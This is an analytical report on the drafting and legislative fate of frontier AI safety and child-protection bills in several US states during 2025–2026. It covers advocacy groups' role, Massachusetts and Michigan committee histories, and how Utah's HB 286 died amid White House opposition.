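The four states' bills became public within two weeks of one another:

| Bill | First public date, 2026 | Short title | Evidence of outside help with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1083 | 15 January | Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act | Secure AI Project's testimony that it worked with the sponsors |
| Utah HB 286 | 19 January | Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act | A press release crediting unnamed experts and child safety groups |
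| Tennessee HB 1898 | 22 January | Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act | Lobbyists registered before introduction, but no statement about drafting |
| Illinois HB 4705 | 29 January | Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act | No statement about drafting |

Work on the Utah bill may well have started before work on Nebraska's, although Nebraska filed first. The two groups had lobbyists registered in Utah in the months before HB 286 appeared, but hired lobbyists in Nebraska only in January. Filing dates are poor evidence of where the text began because they depend on when each legislature meets and how quickly its drafting office works.

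The dates are also too close together for each state to have simply copied the last. Utah's first version is dated four days after Nebraska's first reading, and Tennessee's bill followed three days later. BillTrack50's *TN HB1898* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) show the same nine-word title on the Tennessee bill and the Illinois House bill, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) shows it on the Illinois Senate bill. Two drafting offices are unlikely to have chosen that title independently. Most likely, a common draft existed before 15 January, and Nebraska and Utah renamed it.

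Secure AI Project is the most probable source of that draft, perhaps together with Encode. It had co-sponsored SB 53, acknowledged work on the Nebraska bill, and campaigned for the Utah and Tennessee bills. The Utah bill's press release, carried in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, quotes representatives of both groups and ends with a description of each. TechBuzz News (2026) wrote that Secure AI Project "helped shape the legislation", though that is the outlet's wording, not the group's.

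The link to Illinois is weaker because it rests mainly on the shared title and contents. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Anthropic supported HB 4705, but that doesn't show that Anthropic wrote any of it. The Illinois version also requires audits of large frontier developers, which the Utah and Nebraska bills do not. If one organisation supplied all four drafts, it or the sponsors adapted them to what each legislature might accept.

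### Why children came into it

The child protection provisions attracted supporters who might have ignored a bill on catastrophic risk alone. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists supporting testimony from Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the attorney general's office, among others. Nobody testified against the bill. The Catholic Conference's witness said that both parts of the bill were important but that his organisation was there mainly for child protection.

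Storer opened with two teenagers who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, then moved on to weapons and cyberattacks. She argued that the subjects belonged together because the models that might cause a catastrophe also run the chatbots that children use. That is often true, but it doesn't explain why one statute should cover both, since a chatbot can harm a child even if its model is far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Combining them is easier to justify as a way to win support.

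The advocates supplied the text but did not control it. Before the hearing, banks and other businesses objected that LB 1083 might cover customer service chatbots, so Storer brought an amendment to exclude those chatbots. The committee later replaced the whole bill with a different chatbot bill, LB 939. In Tennessee, the White House also influenced the text, StateScoop reported, citing an analyst's remarks to a state advisory council.

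### Groups that supplied arguments

Other organisations took part in the same debates, but there is no sign that they drafted a frontier bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against using the California template unchanged. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could satisfy SB 53 by publishing a statement that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It also argues that without outside verification the state would catch only egregious violations, and it points to the audit provisions in Illinois and Michigan bills as the remedy. These objections support letting states improve on the template, and Illinois's enacted law partly addresses them.

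The Transparency Coalition works mostly on chatbots and children. In July 2025, its *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) described HB 4668 as related to the RAISE Act, with whistleblower protection added. Its only documented intervention close to a frontier bill was in Nebraska, where its representative testified for LB 939, a rival bill that later displaced LB 1083.

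### Anthropic's transparency framework

Companies also offered legislators a model for legislation. Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while the main state bills were under discussion, and recommended it for use "at the federal, state, or international level", as CSIS recounts. Anthropic wrote this framework for lawmakers, whereas other companies' frameworks describe their internal practices.

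Anthropic's proposal covers only the largest developers and relies on disclosure. It contains the four measures that CSIS found in every bill it compared, including a published safety framework. All the state bills also include the protection of model weights, but the proposal leaves it out, an omission CSIS found surprising. The ten subjects in the California template therefore cannot come from the proposal alone. It more plausibly influenced the bills' general design, since it gave legislators evidence that at least one leading company would accept a disclosure law.

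It is uncertain whether California's disclosure bill influenced Anthropic's proposal or the reverse. The two took shape in the same period, and both drew on safety frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily. CSIS calls the process a coevolution between governments and companies, which fits the evidence better than one side copying the other.

### Networks of legislators

Legislators also exchange ideas directly. Future Caucus, a nonprofit that connects younger lawmakers, runs a national task force on state AI policy. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, leads the task force together with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. In October 2025, three months before he introduced his bill, Fiefia told Pluribus News that concern about a patchwork of state laws was "why we're coming together", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*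 (2026).

The task force gave sponsors a place to compare plans across party lines, but there is no evidence that it distributed the child protection text, and Vermont is not among the four states where that text was introduced. A larger and looser network formed in June 2026, when 203 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws. The letter is weak evidence of how many signatories would sponsor a frontier AI bill, because it is much easier to agree that states should be free to legislate than to agree on a bill.

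### Competing texts

Supporters of lighter regulation have model bills too. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that prepares model bills for state legislators, has produced AI legislation, according to the Cato Institute. A project of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, has called this legislation the best option for states that want to encourage innovation. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which Cato describes as ALEC's "blue-leaning competitor", has formed a working group to coordinate approaches to AI.

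On the afternoon of the LB 1083 hearing, the Nebraska committee first heard LB 1185, a narrower bill on chatbots with disclosure rules and safeguards for minors but no provisions on catastrophic risk. Google, Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber supported it. Tech Nebraska's director praised its safe harbour, which stops developers of foundation models from being automatically liable for what others do with the models. A senator asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Eliot Bostar, whether TechNet, an industry group that had sent a letter, had brought him the bill. Bostar replied that it began with his own interest in the subject and that he then worked with industry on the text.

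LB 1185 competed only with the child protection half of Storer's bill. On catastrophic risk, the trade associations mostly wrote letters of opposition instead of proposing alternative text. CCIA, which represents communications and technology firms, opposed the Nebraska bill in *LB 1083* (2026) and argued in a letter that Tennessee's HB 1898 was not adequately tailored to protecting young people. NetChoice, which had also opposed the Tennessee bill, criticized Illinois's audit requirement as impossible to meet on the proposed timeline, according to Bos's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Legislators who wanted a frontier law therefore had the California template but no comparable industry draft.

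### Are outside groups importing a national agenda?

The Washington Examiner's article argues that the two advocacy groups, which it says have staff and money from the political left, ran coordinated campaigns for AI regulation in three Republican states. Its evidence is mostly about timing. The Nebraska bill appeared days after both groups registered lobbyists there, and Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign the same month he introduced HB 286.

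The records are good evidence that the groups coordinated, but much weaker evidence that the sponsors were carrying out someone else's wishes. Lobbyists normally register before they start work, so the same sequence would appear whether the groups recruited a legislator or the legislator asked for help. A Secure AI Project spokesman told the newspaper that elected officials often approach the organisation, and Encode said that it works with both parties. Storer and Fiefia also had their own reasons to take up the subject. Storer had brought a bill on the dangers of social media to children the year before, and Fiefia had already passed a law on users' control of their data.

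A better objection is that legislators who import a finished text may not notice its flaws, as the stray heading in Utah's bill suggests. At the Nebraska hearing, Senator Dungan asked whether the clause letting the attorney general rewrite key definitions was an unconstitutional delegation of power. Storer said her side had discussed the problem and would welcome suggestions. The hearing exposed the weakness only because a member had read page 12 closely. Sean Owings, a state employee who testified as a private citizen, warned the senators against "cloning California's failed policies". Later that afternoon he told Storer he liked her bill, although he thought it could never reach AI systems run anonymously across thousands of computers.

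Supporters of model legislation can reply that copying is ordinary practice. The ACLU (2026) found that AI bills often reuse language from other bills or from model texts, with small but sometimes significant changes. It compared bills with a model from Workday, a business software company, and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. State legislators often have few staff and short sessions, and a text that another state has debated may well be better than one written from scratch. National trade associations also take their objections from state to state, so a rule against outside influence would exclude both sides.

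Copying also makes compliance easier. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the core duties in California, New York and Illinois appear "intentionally harmonized", although developers must still plan for different agencies, audit rules and whistleblower provisions. Schweikert writes in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois lawmakers sought a de facto national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

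This reply works better for near copies of the California template, such as the Massachusetts bill, than for the child protection bills, which add their own duties. A shared draft reduces the differences between states only in the parts that legislators leave unchanged.

The reply also does not address disclosure. Voters can look up who sponsored a bill and who registered to lobby for it, but they cannot easily find out who wrote its first draft. In Secure AI Project's case, they also cannot find out who paid for the work.

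## What the legislative records show: how the bills fared

Legislators in six states besides California and New York introduced at least eleven frontier safety bills in 2025 and 2026, and only Illinois enacted one. The Massachusetts Senate passed a second measure as part of a much larger bill, which House and Senate negotiators were still discussing in mid-November 2026. The bills in Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah have produced no frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with such laws.

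| Bill and lead sponsors | Control of the legislature | Furthest stage of the frontier text | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (Edly-Allen and Didech, Democrats) | Democratic | Enacted | Signed in July 2026 |
| Massachusetts S.3178, section 106 (Senate Ways and Means Committee) | Democratic | Passed the Senate | In conference committee on 16 November 2026 |
| Massachusetts S.2630 (from a petition by Finegold, Democrat) | Democratic | Approved by a joint committee | Sent to Senate Ways and Means on 16 October 2025 |
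| Michigan HB 4668 (Lightner, Republican) | Split | Approved by House Judiciary | Sent to Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (Storer and Bosn, Republicans) | Officially nonpartisan, with a Republican majority | Committee hearing | Replaced in committee by the text of LB 939 |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Republican | House amendments proposed | Third proposed amendment dated 9 April 2026 |
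| Utah HB 286 (Fiefia, Republican) | Republican | Substitute text in the House | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Democratic | In the House | Returned to the Rules Committee on 27 March 2026 |

Four more Illinois bills, HB 3506, HB 4799, SB 3261 and SB 3312, also failed to become law. Illinois therefore accounts for six of the eleven bills. A success rate of one in eleven would be misleading, because legislators often file several versions of an idea and let one advance. The Illinois House sent HB 4705 back to its Rules Committee under House Rule 19(a), which deals with bills that miss a deadline. Two months later, the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), so it had chosen between texts rather than rejected the subject. Counting by state is fairer. Of the six states, one has a law, one has a bill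 pending and four have neither.

### Massachusetts: the bill stalled but its text moved on

S.2630 appears dead, judging by its own record alone. The last entry in the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill is from 16 October 2025, when a joint committee on technology recommended it and sent it to Senate Ways and Means, which handles spending.

The text then moved into another bill. In the spring of 2026 Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, filed an economic development bill to let the state borrow for grants and construction. It went to a joint committee whose Senate chair was Barry Finegold, the senator behind S.2630. The committee held a hearing on 19 May and approved the bill 18–0 on 22 June, according to the Massachusetts Senate (2026). By the start of July the committee's bill contained a "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". On 1 July two trade associations,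 CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to the committee to oppose that section, warning about the effect of state rules on digital services that cross state lines (CCIA and SIIA, 2026).

The section seems to have been dropped when the bill reached the House floor as H.5562. Representative Cusack of Braintree proposed amendment 166 to add a whole chapter with the same title, which he probably would not have needed to do if the chapter had still been in the bill.

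#### What Cusack proposed

Cusack's text clearly derives from S.2630. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* has the same plan for a public computing cluster and the same drafting oddities, including the missing whistleblower hotline. It also adds three checks on large frontier developers that California's law does not contain.

The first is a public risk report that the company must update at least every 180 days. It covers every frontier model the company has released and any internal model that is materially more capable than those. The report must give readers enough information to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as they would if they knew everything the company knew. This standard is demanding and in tension with the company's right to redact trade secrets and security details.

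The second is a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in July 2027 at the earliest. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with most of its duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework.

The third is an independent evaluation at least every 180 days, which goes well beyond an audit. Suppose a company promises to test whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, then runs a weak test. An auditor could confirm that the company did what it promised. An evaluator would have access to the model, assess the risk separately, and have to say whether it disagreed with the company's conclusion. Michigan's HB 4668 requires only an audit.

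The amendment also tries to limit the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their evaluators. Evaluators may not depend financially on the developer, and nobody who worked on an evaluation may take a job with that developer for a year after the report. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, explore a licensing system and, if the legislature provided money, arrange public or pooled funding. Until that funding existed, the developer could pay the evaluator at market rates, so the conflict would remain at the start, when evaluators would be newest and most in need of clients.

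Cusack also changed the definition of a large frontier developer. California's definition requires more than $500 million in revenue from any source. Cusack's would count only revenue from AI, but would add any frontier developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year. A laboratory that spent that much but had no products would be exempt from California's heavier duties but subject to Cusack's.

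There is little evidence of how much support the amendment had. The legislature lists one additional co-sponsor, Representative Francisco Paulino, and one deadline in the text is still in brackets, apparently because the drafters had not settled it. CCIA and SIIA opposed the amendment too, mainly because of the audits, which they said raised significant practical problems. Their letter gives January 2027 as the start date for audits, six months earlier than the published text, so they may have read an earlier draft.

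The House passed the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 in the week of 6 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026). It is unclear whether the House had first adopted Cusack's amendment. The vote count doesn't settle this, because the bill was a $561 million borrowing package and few members would have opposed it over one section on AI.

#### The Senate's version

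The Senate Ways and Means Committee, which had held S.2630 for nine months, replaced the House's entire bill with its own text on 16 July. Section 106 of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178* (2026) is again a frontier AI act. It follows California more closely than Cusack did but departs from S.2630.

| | S.2630, October 2025 | Cusack's amendment, July 2026 | Senate's S.3178, July 2026 |
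|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | More than $500 million in revenue |
| Subjects in the safety framework | Ten | Eleven; adds the name of the responsible officer | Eleven; adds the ability of models to automate AI research |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Not a reportable incident | Reportable | Reportable |
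| Outside checks | None required | Yearly audit, and evaluation every 180 days | None required; a commission would consider audits |

The Senate's framework adds one subject, models that can do AI research. A company would have to assess how far its models can do this and whether that ability makes catastrophes more likely or risks harder to monitor. California's ten subjects include the risks of using models internally but do not single out automated research.

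On incidents, the Senate adopted much the same wider definition as the Utah and Nebraska bills, which closes the largest gap in S.2630.

The Senate text has its own drafting error. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days. The Massachusetts wording is "not less than 30 days after such modification", which, read literally, sets a minimum wait instead of a deadline. The negotiators could easily fix this, but it shows that lawmakers can introduce errors even when they start from a finished statute.

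Senators offered changes during the debate. Senator Rush proposed an amendment, published as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), to define "covered employee", California's term for the safety staff it protects as whistleblowers. The committee's definitions did not include the term. It is unclear whether the Senate accepted the amendment.

The Massachusetts Senate put off deciding whether developers should have to hire outside auditors. Its bill would set up a commission to consider that question, among others, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. The delay fits CSIS's theory that SB 53 has a lock-in effect on other states.

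The Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The frontier section was again a small part of the bill, but the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) put AI in the headline, and both Finegold and Michael Rodrigues, the chair of Ways and Means, listed limits on AI among the bill's merits. Public backing from the chair of the spending committee is better evidence of support for those limits than a lopsided vote on a borrowing bill.

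#### What the negotiators have to settle

A conference committee of three senators and three representatives must agree on one text, which both chambers would then have to approve. In earlier sessions, the legislature had to finish conference negotiations by 31 July. Under new rules, that date was only the deadline for sending bills to conference, and negotiators have until 5 January 2027, according to *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026), an interview by the New England public broadcaster NEPM. The economic development bill was still in conference on 16 November. Reporter Alison Kuznitz told NEPM that there was "no real sense of urgency" and little public information about the talks. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of 23 November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

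How hard the talks will be depends partly on whether the House adopted amendment 166, which remains unclear. If it did, both chambers want a frontier law and disagree mostly about audits and evaluations. If it did not, House negotiators must decide whether to accept a whole chapter that their bill lacked.

The frontier section is part of a larger borrowing package that legislators and the governor want, so it may pass without winning a majority by itself. But it could also fail because of unrelated provisions in the package. The Senate's bill would allow two-family homes on every residential lot in the state and change a tax rebate law that voters approved, and a dispute over either could delay the whole package past the deadline.

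### Michigan: four committee referrals

Michigan's HB 4668 has been under consideration for longer but has made less progress. In June 2025 it went to the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, which considered it on 10 September. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce objected that the requirements were burdensome and impractical, and that separate state laws could leave companies with conflicting rules. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the Chamber also warned of harm to open-source development. The committee approved the bill without amendment.

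The Michigan Legislature's *Journal of the House* (2025) records that Lightner's committee reported two bills on 11 September. One, a change to the mental health code, went to second reading, the stage at which the full House debates a bill. The other, HB 4668, went to a second committee, Communications and Technology. A week later the House moved it to a third, Regulatory Reform, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025).

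In September 2025, a committee recommended passing Michigan's HB 4668. LegiPlex labels this step "Report Pass", which means that the committee endorsed the bill, not that the House passed it. Six months later, on 19 March 2026, the House sent the bill back to the Communications and Technology committee. That is the latest action in LegiList's *HB 4668*, and a June copy of LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* shows nothing later.

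These entries don't include a reason for the moves. House leaders may have wanted members with more technical knowledge to examine the bill, or to keep it off the floor without voting against a bill from their own party. The second explanation fits the bill's return to a committee that had already held it for a week without acting on it. Bloomberg Government had reported gridlock around the bill as early as July 2025, despite support from both parties.

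Michigan's two-year session ends in December 2026. To become law, HB 4668 would need approval from a House committee, the Republican House, the Democratic Senate and the governor within a few weeks. That is possible in principle, since legislatures often pass bills in a rush after an election, but nothing in the bill's record since March suggests it will happen.

### Nebraska and Tennessee: the frontier half falls away

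Nebraska's LB 1083 lost all its frontier provisions when the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee replaced its text with the chatbot bill LB 939. A tracker that marks LB 1083 only as "amended" would not show that these provisions were removed.

The bill's coalition may help explain this. Supporters who had joined to protect children got most of what they wanted from a chatbot bill, so few of them would abandon it over the loss of the frontier text. The absence of listed opponents at a hearing is therefore weak evidence that a bill will survive intact, particularly when trade associations have objected by letter.

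The outcome of Tennessee's HB 1898 is the least certain. Neither Brennen's July count nor AEI's October list includes a frontier law from Tennessee, so the narrower text that followed the White House's input did not become one.

### Connecticut, Vermont and New Jersey

Whether Connecticut belongs in the tally depends on the definition. Brennen counted it for a narrow whistleblower provision, which does not by itself require companies to write a safety framework or report incidents. AEI did not list Connecticut among the states that had enacted frontier oversight, so it evidently used a stricter definition.

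Two more states acted in 2026 by Brennen's broader test, but only Illinois did by AEI's. AEI's stricter test is better for judging whether a pattern is forming, because most of the other duties depend on a company having a safety framework. An employee can report that a company has broken its framework, for example, only if it has one. Connecticut's provision is still useful, because it could reveal dangers that no company would disclose voluntarily.

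AEI's list of states with frontier laws does not include Vermont, where H.341 was introduced, or New Jersey. The caption of one map of state laws lists New Jersey as having a frontier law, but this is probably a mistake. Counting an extra state would be a large error, since it would raise the number of frontier laws from three to four.

### Party, time and committees

The clearest pattern is in party control. In all three states that enacted laws (California, New York and Illinois), Democrats held both chambers and the governorship. They also did in Massachusetts, where legislation is pending.

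This proves little. If chance alone had decided which of the six later states enacted a law, the state would have been one of the two under full Democratic control, Illinois and Massachusetts, one time in three. Adding California and New York gives three laws among eight states, four of them Democratic. If chance had picked the three states, all of them would have been Democratic in 4 of the 56 possible combinations, or about 7 per cent of the time. That is suggestive, but the eight states are not a random sample. California is home to several leading AI companies, and New York's governor deliberately matched her state's law to California's.

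Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah all had Republican majorities, but their bills also combined frontier rules with child protection, and the White House intervened in two of the three states. Either of these factors could explain the failures as well as party does. Two bills with the combined text also failed in Illinois under Democratic control, which is limited evidence that the text itself was a handicap. However, Illinois legislators also had a frontier bill without the child provisions, so they could drop the combined bills without giving up on frontier rules.

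The sponsor's party does not help to separate the causes. Republicans led the bills in Michigan, Nebraska and Utah, and Democrats led the texts that advanced in Illinois and Massachusetts. A Republican sponsor in a Democratic legislature, or the reverse, would be a better test. The votes do not show a simple party split either. Many Republicans must have voted for SB 315 in Illinois, because every House member who voted on it supported it and the state Senate passed it 52 to 5.

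Session length may also matter. Utah's regular session lasts 45 days and Nebraska's lasts 60 legislative days in even-numbered years, while the legislatures of Massachusetts and Michigan work through most of the year. The long Massachusetts session gave Finegold a second chance after S.2630 stalled. Michigan's legislature had just as much time but did nothing comparable, so a long session seems to give legislators more opportunities but doesn't ensure that they use them.

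Michigan and Massachusetts show how far a determined sponsor can carry a bill. Lightner chaired the Michigan committee that approved HB 4668, and Finegold co-chaired the Massachusetts committee that approved the economic development bill. Their influence secured the first favourable votes, but others decided what happened next. Massachusetts's Ways and Means Committee eventually wrote a frontier section itself, while Michigan's House kept referring HB 4668 to new committees. A favourable committee vote is therefore a poor sign of a bill's prospects if its sponsor runs the committee, though these are only two cases, and the sponsors faced different parties, chambers and opponents.

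### Conditions in 2027

The two-year sessions of Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska and Tennessee all end by early January 2027, so sponsors there will have to file new bills if they want to try again. They could start from texts other than the 2025 versions. Massachusetts legislators, for example, could refile the Senate's section 106, with its wider definition of an incident, or Cusack's text, with its evaluations. The four state legislatures that did not meet in 2026, including that of Texas, are also due to meet in 2027.

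The November 2026 elections changed which officials will consider these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

More states are now under Democratic control, which may help frontier bills. But Democratic governors have sometimes been an obstacle. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating a much weaker text. Massachusetts has been under full Democratic control throughout, yet its frontier text is still pending more than a year after a committee first approved it.

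Most frontier bills make the attorney general the enforcer, but the new attorneys general have a limited role for now because none of those five states has a frontier law. An attorney general could recommend one, as the Nebraska attorney general's office did when it supported LB 1083, but the legislature would still have to pass it.

Voters did not clearly ask for frontier laws either. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined two subjects, and someone worried about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on whether a developer should report stolen model weights. Many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, and work on those promises could take committee time away from frontier bills as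 easily as it could help them.

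## How the Utah bill failed

HB 286 died in the Utah House of Representatives on 6 March 2026 without a vote by the full chamber. A House committee had approved it unanimously in January, but the House halted it on the floor on 5 February, a week before the White House called it "unfixable" in a memo. The memo therefore did not cause the halt, but it probably helped keep the bill from coming back. White House officials may already have been pressing the sponsor before the halt.

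### From committee to the floor

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored the bill, once managed a team at Google that helped other companies use an early AI model. He came away believing that big technology companies put profit first, according to Riccardi's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. He introduced HB 286 on 20 January. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and protecting children, report safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

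The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee heard the bill a week later. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, helped Fiefia present it, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). Most of the other supporters came from parents' and child safety groups. The industry group TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, spoke against it. The committee voted 8 to 0 to advance a revised version, with two members absent. Fiefia sat on the committee and cast one of the eight votes.

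The bill reached the House floor on 5 February. During debate, Fiefia told members about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after discussing his mental health with ChatGPT. Raine's family is suing OpenAI. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which means postponing it but leaving it on the calendar.

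A circled bill can return quickly. The Utah Senate circled HB 438, Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, on 4 March and took it up again the next day, according to PRIA's legislative tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). But the House never returned to HB 286. The Utah Legislature's list of actions shows that the House sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 3 March. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the clerk struck the enacting clause, the words that would have given the bill legal force.

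| Date, 2026 | HB 286 and the White House | HB 438, on companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | House committee approves HB 286, 8–0 | Not yet introduced |
| 2 February | Awaiting floor debate | Introduced |
| 5 February | House circles the bill | Awaiting a committee |
| 12 February | White House memo | House committee approves it, 8–1 |
| 20 February | Still circled | House passes it, 68–1 |
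| 3 March | House sends the bill to Rules | Sent to the Senate floor |
| 5 March | In the Rules Committee | Senate defeats it, 12–15 |
| 6 March | Filed among bills not passed | Filed among bills not passed |

### Conflicting accounts of its death

Press reports differ on how HB 286 ended. Broadband Breakfast wrote that it died in the Senate, perhaps because the White House had addressed its memo to the Senate's majority leader. Keith (2026) wrote in the same outlet's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it. KSL first reported in *Utah built a shield against AI harm* that the bill had passed, then published a correction.

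The legislative record contradicts all three. It has no Senate entries for HB 286, and a second copy, kept by the Better Utah Institute, also ends with the bill in the House file for bills not passed. Neither copy lists a withdrawal. The clerk's action on 6 March was not a sign of one, since the clerk did the same that day with HB 438, which the Senate had voted down. Fiefia may have agreed privately to stop pushing for a vote, which would explain Keith's wording, but he did not formally withdraw the bill.

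Errors about the memo's date matter more, because they change which event could have caused the other. The memo is dated 12 February, a week after the House circled the bill, but UPR placed it days before Snider's motion, which makes the halt look like a direct response. The law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) dates the memo to 15 February.

### Did the White House kill the bill?

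In the one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, says it is "categorically opposed" to the bill and views it as "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

Federal pressure had begun earlier, in private. White House officials spoke with Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward, according to Axios's *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. Axios published this soon after the memo, so the first conversations probably took place around the start of February, possibly before the House circled the bill on 5 February. Axios's unnamed source said the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

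The best evidence that federal opposition mattered comes from Mike Schultz, the Republican Speaker of the House. In the week after the memo, he told reporters he could understand "some of the concerns the Trump administration had with that bill" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*). He objected to states using their laws to tell the federal government what to do on national security, and said the House would keep studying the bill. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Republican Senate sponsor, also said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026).

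Both men spoke after the halt, so their statements are better evidence of why the House left HB 286 circled for a month than of why Snider circled it.

#### Time and money

The short session does not explain HB 286's failure well. The bill reached the floor with a month left. Fiefia introduced the chatbot bill two weeks after HB 286, and the House passed the chatbot bill 18 days later.

Cost is not a much better explanation. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) puts the net cost to the state's main funds at $105,000 a year plus a one-time $54,800. The estimate became public the day before the House circled the bill, so leaders may at first have wanted to settle the budget before voting. But a cost that small is unlikely to have kept an otherwise welcome bill off the floor until March.

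#### Industry, the governor and the Senate

Industry lobbying may have contributed. TechNet's testimony won no votes in committee, but lobbyists could have had more success with House leaders in private. After the session, Fiefia said he would work "with industry and stakeholders" to refine the bill, which suggests that companies still had objections. No legislator is reported to have blamed industry opposition for the halt, though legislators would have little reason to say so publicly.

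Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, probably did not cause the bill's failure. A week after the memo, he said that regulation "should be left to the states" and promised to act against companies that sell sexualized chatbots to children. He was defending the state's authority, and the child protection half of the bill in particular. He neither clearly endorsed the rules on catastrophic risk nor threatened to veto them.

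The Senate's role is harder to judge because HB 286 never got there. Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader who received the memo, supported other AI legislation. He sponsored the chatbot bill in the Senate, and he told Fox 13, in *New task force aims to guide AI responsibly in Utah*, that the state should regulate AI in a way that puts humans first, to the extent that it can. House leaders might still have seen little point in debating a bill that he had been asked to stop. The Senate's defeat of the chatbot bill, despite Cullimore's sponsorship, shows that a House majority did not guarantee passage in the Senate.

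State Republicans also had their own doubts. Cabrera reports that their leaders were unwilling to go as far as regulating how companies develop AI, because developers might leave for countries with laxer laws. Senator Daniel McCay, a Republican, said that HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". This seems exaggerated, since the bill would have imposed no duties on a Utah start-up that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But the belief could have turned legislators against HB 286 even without pressure from Washington.

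#### What the other AI bills suggest

The legislature was willing to regulate AI that year. According to KSL's *Utah businesses adapt to AI as lawmakers work on new rules*, legislators sent nine AI-related bills to the governor, while four failed. On 5 March the legislature adopted HB 276, which puts duties on large online platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Legislature adopted Artificial Intelligence Modifications Bill (HB 276) including design requirement* (2026). Cox signed it later that month. The House also voted 69 to 0 for HB 320, which revised the work of the state's AI policy office.

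The chatbot bill is the closest comparison to HB 286, although it also failed. It would have required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and barred the chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The two bills had the same House sponsor and came before the House in the same month. In committee, one member voted against the chatbot bill and none voted against HB 286. Yet Schultz promised to move the chatbot bill forward, and 68 members voted for it, while the House never voted on HB 286.

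HB 286 differed from the other bill in at least two important ways. It regulated frontier developers, and the White House had publicly condemned it. The comparison rules out a general reluctance to regulate AI or a dislike of Fiefia as the cause of the failure, but it doesn't show whether the bill's subject or the federal opposition was responsible. The most plausible explanation is that House leaders had doubts about regulating developers and that the White House gave them a strong reason not to overcome those doubts.

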